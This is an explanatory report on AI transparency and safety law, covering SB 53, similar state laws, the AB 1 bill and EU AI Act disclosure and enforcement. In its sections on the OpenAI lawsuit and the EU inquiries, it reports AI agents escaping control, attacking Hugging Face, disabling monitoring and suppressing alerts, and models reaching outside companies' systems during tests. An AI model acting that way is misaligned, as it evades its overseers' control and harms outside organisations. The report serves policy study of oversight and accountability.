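The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, its kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could fit all this on one page, and that page would probably earn fewer than 20 of the AI Transparency Atlas's 100 points.

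A large developer has to add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators would meet the requirement to disclose their role by saying so, provided its framework hadn't promised any.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Made-up facts, social bias and most conversations about self-harm fall outside this definition, although they take up much of a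 typical system card. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing an ordinary refusal rate.

The law lets developers put the required information in a model card or system card instead of a separate document. This avoids duplication, but someone checking compliance may have to find four summaries in a 300-page card. It is also unclear whether a link to an earlier model's card is enough. The law requires a report "containing" the listed items, which suggests that a link isn't enough, but a court might be more lenient.

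The law partly defines what counts as release, which completeness rubrics often don't. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A preview for selected customers would therefore normally require a report, but a copy sent to outside testers wouldn't.

The safety framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must publish the new version with a justification, which should make unannounced changes less common.

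### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General can ask for it in a later investigation. No outside body has to confirm that a redaction was justified, whereas the STREAM reporting standard would require that confirmation before giving credit for withheld details.

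Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover an honest mistake such as the mismatched risk levels in Anthropic's Fable 5 card.

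Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat a report with four missing risk ratings as one violation or as four.

### Judging a developer by its own rules

Deciding whether a developer has complied comes down to four questions.

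| Question | Example of a failure | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | A company publishes no risk summary | The company's website |
| Was it on time? | The card appears a week after the model | Publication dates and archived pages |
| Is it true? | The company describes monitoring that it didn't do | Internal records and staff |
| Did the company follow its framework? | It promised a risk rating and never made one | The framework, the model report and internal records |

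Anyone can investigate the first two from outside, but the last two often depend on information that only the company has. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on any investigation.

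SB 53 sets no minimum level of safe behaviour for models. Under the act, a company could report truthfully that its model gives expert help with biological weapons and still release it, provided that the company's own framework allowed this, though other laws might prevent the release. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act that transparency isn't enough, and that safety also depends on developers "taking due care".

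Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to rating every model in four categories breaks the law if it misses one, but it can avoid that risk by writing that it "may consider" such ratings. SaferAI found a lot of this loose wording in the 2025 frameworks. Frameworks must cover ten subjects, which sets a minimum for their content, but a company can address a subject without committing to anything measurable.

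### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The first prominent dispute over SB 53 is about whether a company followed its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 14 September 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirement. Under it, OpenAI would assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each danger, with particular safeguards required at each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentions the tiers.

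Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, stressed how much freedom the law gave OpenAI. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he told Nolan and Forlini, but a company then has to follow the rules it chose.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical". OpenAI called that policy the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

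The legal dispute is therefore about which document OpenAI has to follow. If the May framework is the one SB 53 requires, OpenAI had to assign the tiers and summarise the results in each model's report. If it assigned them privately, it failed to publish the results, and if it never assigned them, it failed to follow its framework. The law penalises both failures. If the May document only explains how the older policy meets the law, the published Preparedness results might be enough.

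OpenAI's argument is fairly strong for hacking, where it published the worst available rating, though under another name. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI published relevant evidence, including its finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but without a tier, readers can't tell which of the promised safeguards should apply.

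If the Midas Project is right on every point, OpenAI left out an assessment it had promised, but that wouldn't show that Astra is more dangerous than its rivals. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does.

### The Attorney General's response

California Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the allegation. He was already investigating OpenAI over a separate matter, its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him on 30 September as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about incidents like the Hugging Face attack and said his department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California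 laws.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. He may have chosen these older laws because they offer more than fines. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

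The lawsuit still depends partly on whether OpenAI's documents were true. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. If he proves these allegations, the models' behaviour will have been evidence that the company's statements were misleading.

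In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack.

The complaint also gives an unusually direct measure of incomplete disclosure. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, at most about a third. Nobody scoring OpenAI's published documents could have calculated this share, because they wouldn't have known about the undisclosed incidents.

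OpenAI may not have had to report any of these incidents under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to provoke deception.

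Boone describes a case that might be a closer match. OpenAI discovered that agents it used in-house could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, as reported in October. Even in that case, the state would have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Reports that reach the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that gives the number of incidents it reviewed but does not name the companies involved.

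### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the Illinois law, S.B. 315, along with the California and New York laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

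New York came closest to judging models as well as documents. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred the release of models that pose certain risks. Under such a rule, a developer would have to withhold a dangerous model even if it had reported the danger honestly. The June version also required companies to report safety incidents publicly, whereas California keeps these reports confidential.

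California passed SB 53 three months later, and both New York and Illinois used it as a blueprint, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Bailey's summary of the enacted laws doesn't include a ban on releases. New York's law, like California's, includes private reporting on models that companies use in-house. A developer can therefore reuse much of its documentation across states but still has to check each state's deadlines and definitions.

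### Whether disclosure needs independent checks

The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Recent evaluations support this. OpenAI's old tests for disallowed content became too easy, so a law that had set a pass mark on them would now be nearly useless. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* adds that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. That keeps costs low for careful companies and makes it harder for competitors to save money by doing less.

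This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against independent checks. A law could let developers choose their own methods and still require someone else to confirm that they used them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, so that later laws can be better informed. The report argues that, in return for this freedom, government bodies should be able to verify what companies tell them.

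California's law relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives confidential reports, protects whistleblowers and can sue, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections or audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. After finishing work on their report, one writer moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, another moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group moved to OpenAI.

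Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is more critical. It rates the law itself on ten principles, using a four-level scale.

| Rating | Principles |
|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| 1 (vague) | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability |
| 0 (absent) | Data stewardship, explainability |

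If the top level is 3, the law earns 11 of 30 points. It rates low on safety and accountability because it doesn't ban the deployment of dangerous models or require independent audits. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, did both. The analysis concludes that disclosure alone doesn't adequately address catastrophic risk, and that the law should require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

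The analysis is right about audits, but SB 53 requires more than the "disclosure of intentions" it describes. Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and follow their frameworks. A separate state law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, so the zero for data stewardship is misleading as a judgment of California's rules as a whole.

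The OpenAI cases show where verification would help most. An auditor could have checked whether the company had assigned the missing risk tiers and counted the incidents long before the Attorney General sued. It is much less certain that an auditor could have prevented the July attack, because that would have depended on the auditor's power to make OpenAI change its tests.

### AB 1 and state-assigned evaluators

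On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would add independent checks to SB 53. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would place evaluators inside large frontier developers. The state would assign the evaluators so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

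AB 1 would also broaden the law's scope and give the state more power (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026; Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
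| Casualties for a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside evaluation | The developer discloses how much there was | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

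The bill would measure a company's size by its research spending, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, which SB 53 exempts from its most important duties. It would also require companies to report recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies' willingness to disclose them.

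Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks both before using a model in-house and before releasing it. Together with the emergency powers, this would bring California closer to regulating what models do. A developer that honestly reported a dangerous model could be ordered to stop using it, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to publish the report and follow its own framework.

Bonta is a sponsor of AB 1, and Mowshowitz lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have welcomed it, though they don't speak for their companies. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He argues that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers. This is his reply to the likely objection that heavy rules favour the largest companies.

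Finding enough qualified evaluators could be harder. They would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company had left out, and the companies they would be checking compete to hire the same people.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify these reports, according to Newsweek, and the state could limit how much computing power goes to frontier research.

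Neither bill is law, but both can move forward when the Legislature returns in January 2027. Newsom will be leaving office by then. His administration has recommended baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down, and Lost Coast Outpost reports that he plans an executive order to start the administrative work early.

Congress could also override California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would, for three years after it passed, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft yet.

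## Disclosure duties in the European Union and how compliance is judged

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) to document much more than California's SB 53 does. Most of that documentation goes to regulators and business customers. The main document every developer must publish is a summary of its training data, and researchers in Dublin now grade these summaries. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce the risks those models pose, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, can judge developers' conduct as well as their documents.

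### Three documents for three audiences

| Document | Who can read it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, design choices, training methods, data, computing power, energy use, test results |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Capabilities and limits, how to integrate the model, acceptable uses, the type and origin of the training data |
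| Summary of training content | The public | Types and sources of training data, on a template from the AI Office |

Developers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for websites that opt out of data mining.

A second tier of duties applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

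Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Their technical documentation must describe the evaluations and red teaming in detail. The AI Act makes mitigation itself a legal duty, though it sets no numerical limit on risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow its own framework.

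### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act describes these duties in general terms. A General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Code is voluntary, while the template for summaries of training data is mandatory. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance with the Act by other means. xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

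The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which combines the first two documents in the table. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Training compute and energy use, for example, go only to authorities. Signatories keep the form up to date, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing some of it but doesn't require this.

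The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework covering four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI promised to rate the same four in the framework at issue in California. Signatories then send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, normally by the time they release the model in the EU.

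In the model report, the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes the results of the risk evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not having used any. The STREAM standard calls for much of the same information, such as example questions and the evidence that would have changed the developer's mind, which readers couldn't find in the 2025 public reports.

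### How a developer can comply while the public sees little

Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) expect developers to meet most of the Act's requirements through confidential documents.

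Confidential disclosure lets a regulator see details that would help a competitor or an attacker if published. A developer also has less reason to be vague when its rivals won't read the answer. But the public has to trust that the regulator asks for the documents, understands them and acts on what it finds.

A low public score is poor evidence that a developer has broken EU law, because the developer may have complied confidentially. The AI Transparency Atlas searches only public text, so a developer could give the AI Office every item on the Act's list of technical documentation and still score close to zero. Tests that the AI Safety Index records as "Not Mentioned" might be described in a model report submitted to the AI Office. A high score does not show compliance either, since the public documents may lack details the AI Office is entitled to see.

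### The exemption for free and open-source models

The Act exempts some open models from the first two documents in the table. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A qualifying developer based outside the EU also doesn't need an authorised representative in the EU.

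The exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the public summary of training data. The summary is still needed because the weights don't reveal what data the developer used.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the largest open-weight models probably have to provide the same documents as developers of closed ones. According to Commission guidelines from July 2025, a developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or limits it to research or non-commercial use. The same applies if the licence restricts companies with more than a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. The guidelines allow narrow safety restrictions, so a developer could probably forbid weapons development without losing the exemption.

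IBM, for example, releases its Granite models under the permissive Apache licence, and training an 8-billion-parameter Granite model took about 6% of the computing that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. IBM would therefore be exempt from the documentation for authorities and customers, but would still have to provide a training summary for each new model.

### What the public summary contains

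The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Developers that scrape the web must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The list includes the top 10% of domains by volume, or less for small companies, so a blogger whose site isn't listed can't tell from it whether a model was trained on their work.

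Developers can also be vague about the amount of training data. For text, they can tick one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. One model in the middle band could have 10,000 times as much data as another. A ticked box wouldn't earn the transparency index's point for data size, which requires a number. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by Open Future, which had proposed its own template, criticises the AI Office for accepting such ranges instead of precise figures.

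Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* adds that developers can leave out information about these older models if it is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to provide, as long as they say so and explain why.

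### Scoring a summary with 242 questions

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz turned the template into 242 questions, each about a single piece of information. The first 30 cover the document itself, including whether it is easy to find and has a version number. The others follow the template.

| Section | Questions |
|---|---|
| The document itself | 30 |
| General information | 54 |
| Public datasets | 26 |
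| Private datasets | 27 |
| Scraped data | 46 |
| User data | 14 |
| Synthetic and other data | 28 |
| Data processing | 17 |

An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Methodology*). Each question belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. Questions that don't apply don't count, so a developer that used no synthetic data doesn't lose points for not describing any.

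The two accounts of the method combine the sections differently. If a summary earns pₛ of the mₛ points available in section s, and k sections apply, the two totals are roughly:

Average of sections = (1/k) Σ (pₛ / mₛ)

Pooled points = Σpₛ / Σmₛ

The paper describes the first method, and the methodology page describes the second. Averaging the paper's section scores doesn't reproduce its totals, so the team presumably pooled the points. The choice of method makes a large difference to the scores of the first five summaries, which the team found in January 2026.

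| Model | Transparency, published | Transparency, averaged | Usefulness, published | Usefulness, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9 (A) | 95.2 (A+) | 97.1 (A+) | 94.5 (A) |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0 (B+) | 93.2 (A) | 71.1 (C+) | 83.5 (B+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0 (B+) | 92.5 (A) | 94.7 (A) | 92.3 (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5 (B+) | 86.3 (B+) | 86.0 (B+) | 69.8 (C+) |
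| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3 (D) | 34.5 (D) | 24.5 (F) | 30.3 (D) |

Seven of the ten grades would change if the section scores were averaged instead of pooled. SmolLM3 would drop the most because it scored zero for usefulness on synthetic data, where Hugging Face had left out one field and put its contents in the next. That section makes up a fifth of the total under averaging and much less under pooling. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last under either method, but SmolLM3 and Bielik swap places on usefulness.

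Microsoft's low score reflects gaps in its document. The company answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data. But Microsoft never labelled the document as the summary the Act requires, and it probably has until 2027 to publish one because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

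Bria AI had an easier task because it trains only on licensed data and had little to disclose in most sections. Leaving out inapplicable questions is fair, but as a result two summaries with the same grade can contain very different amounts of information.

The scores are also a weak measure of whether the summaries are accurate. The team generally assumes that a developer's statements are true unless the summary contradicts itself, so a well-written false summary could get an A. One person scored each summary and another checked the scores, but the team did not record disagreements. This provides less evidence of reliability than the independent double scoring used for the transparency index.

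A grade doesn't show whether a developer has complied with the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that do more than the minimum. A developer could therefore lose points for omitting something the template doesn't require.

### The results by December 2026

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's project website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64 and was still evaluating 16. The site also listed 46 other models that appeared to need a summary, but the lab had found none for them.

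| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Ten summaries scored at least a B+ on both measures, all from smaller developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. The best-known companies scored much lower.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
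|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | None | None | 4 |

IBM's row is the most surprising. The company earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its models in the 2025 transparency index, yet the lab couldn't find a summary on the EU template for four newer Granite models. xAI, which scored nothing on training data in the index, did slightly better in this table than Anthropic. These comparisons involve different models and times, but a company's general reputation for disclosure is evidently a poor guide to whether it has published a particular document.

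Open weights don't guarantee a good summary either. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both measures, while the leaders include projects whose aims include openness about data. Such projects also face less risk of copyright lawsuits than a company that scraped much of the web.

The list of missing summaries is preliminary and probably contains errors. It includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which came out in April 2025, so its summary should not be due until 2027. It also includes two versions of GPT-5.6 but not a third, for which the lab found a summary. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset built from the published summaries, notes that there is no central registry. A scorer therefore has to search each developer's website and can easily miss a summary.

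### A year of skirting the mandate

For the first year, developers had a legal duty to publish the summaries, but the Commission couldn't yet penalise them for not doing so. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, that they had found no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They suspected that the companies were exploiting the delay in enforcement to disclose as little as possible. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required.

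Some companies published a paragraph on their training data outside the required template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* cites the Gemini 3 Pro model card as an example, which lists broad categories of data. That paragraph might earn some credit under a completeness rubric, but it doesn't meet the duty to use the template.

Blankvoort and colleagues were commenting on their own research, and Gahntz leads AI policy at the Mozilla Foundation, which supported it. Still, their strongest argument is easy to check: small open-source teams had completed the template, so well-funded companies could have too. A large company has more data to describe and more lawsuits to worry about, which may explain why it would publish a cautious summary, but doesn't explain a failure to publish any summary.

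Leading developers had published no summaries in March but dozens by December. The Commission's powers took effect in August, so the prospect of fines is a likely reason for the increase, although there was no comparison group. The grades suggest that this prospect increased the number of summaries more than it improved their quality. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Judy Hanwen Shen (2026) distinguishes an enforcement gap, where developers don't disclose what the law requires, from an impact gap, where disclosure doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands. The EU has begun to close the enforcement gap, but there is little evidence yet on the impact gap.

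### What a better summary would still hide

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even detailed summaries wouldn't be enough to hold developers accountable. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset, but not why the developer chose it or how anyone could contest that choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers select pages. Earlier research found that this selection can favour older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions.

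Orr adds that documentation usually turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story after the fact, so readers can't see where the developer might have decided differently. Orr therefore wants developers to disclose their reasons and methods as well as the contents.

This objection is strongest for bias. Someone who wants to know why a model handles Polish badly needs to know how the developer filtered and weighted its data, which a list of domains won't show. The objection is weaker for copyright, because a novelist mainly needs to know whether the developer used her book, not why. Orr's main example of vagueness is OpenAI's disclosure under California's training data law, but the EU template covers more, including the names and general behaviour of a developer's crawlers. If developers were asked for reasons, they could also write persuasive ones after the fact, which outsiders would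 find harder to check than a list of websites.

### Enforcement powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

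The Commission usually starts by requesting information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can be fined if it ignores that too. The Commission can also test the model itself or tell the company to take specific measures. The procedural rules, in force since 10 August and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

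The Commission could use an evaluation to compare a confidential model report with the model's behaviour, which almost no public scorer can do. But its capacity is limited, as the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Restricting market access would also do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

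The AI Office can draw on sources other than what developers send it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. Reports through these channels could expose a document that looks complete but is false.

### Which questions concern documents and which concern conduct

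The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that hadn't published a training summary. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers got no such request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Whether a company received a request therefore doesn't show whether it complies.

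| Question | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| Has the developer published a training summary? | Documents |
| How does it comply with copyright rules? | Both, since it needs a written policy and must follow it |
| Can people or AI systems steal the model? | Conduct |
| Can a model break out of its test environment? | Conduct |
| What access do outside evaluators get, and does the developer act on their advice? | Conduct |
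| How does it monitor use after release? | Conduct |

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly about conduct. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Euronews).

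The Commission has not opened formal proceedings or found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law, although news reports have called this an investigation. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January.

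The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the model was already on the market when it escaped.

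The answer also matters for other companies. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers such tests, the EU's conduct rules would have a large gap at the stage when developers try out their models' most dangerous capabilities. Developers would still have to answer the Commission's formal requests truthfully, because it can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
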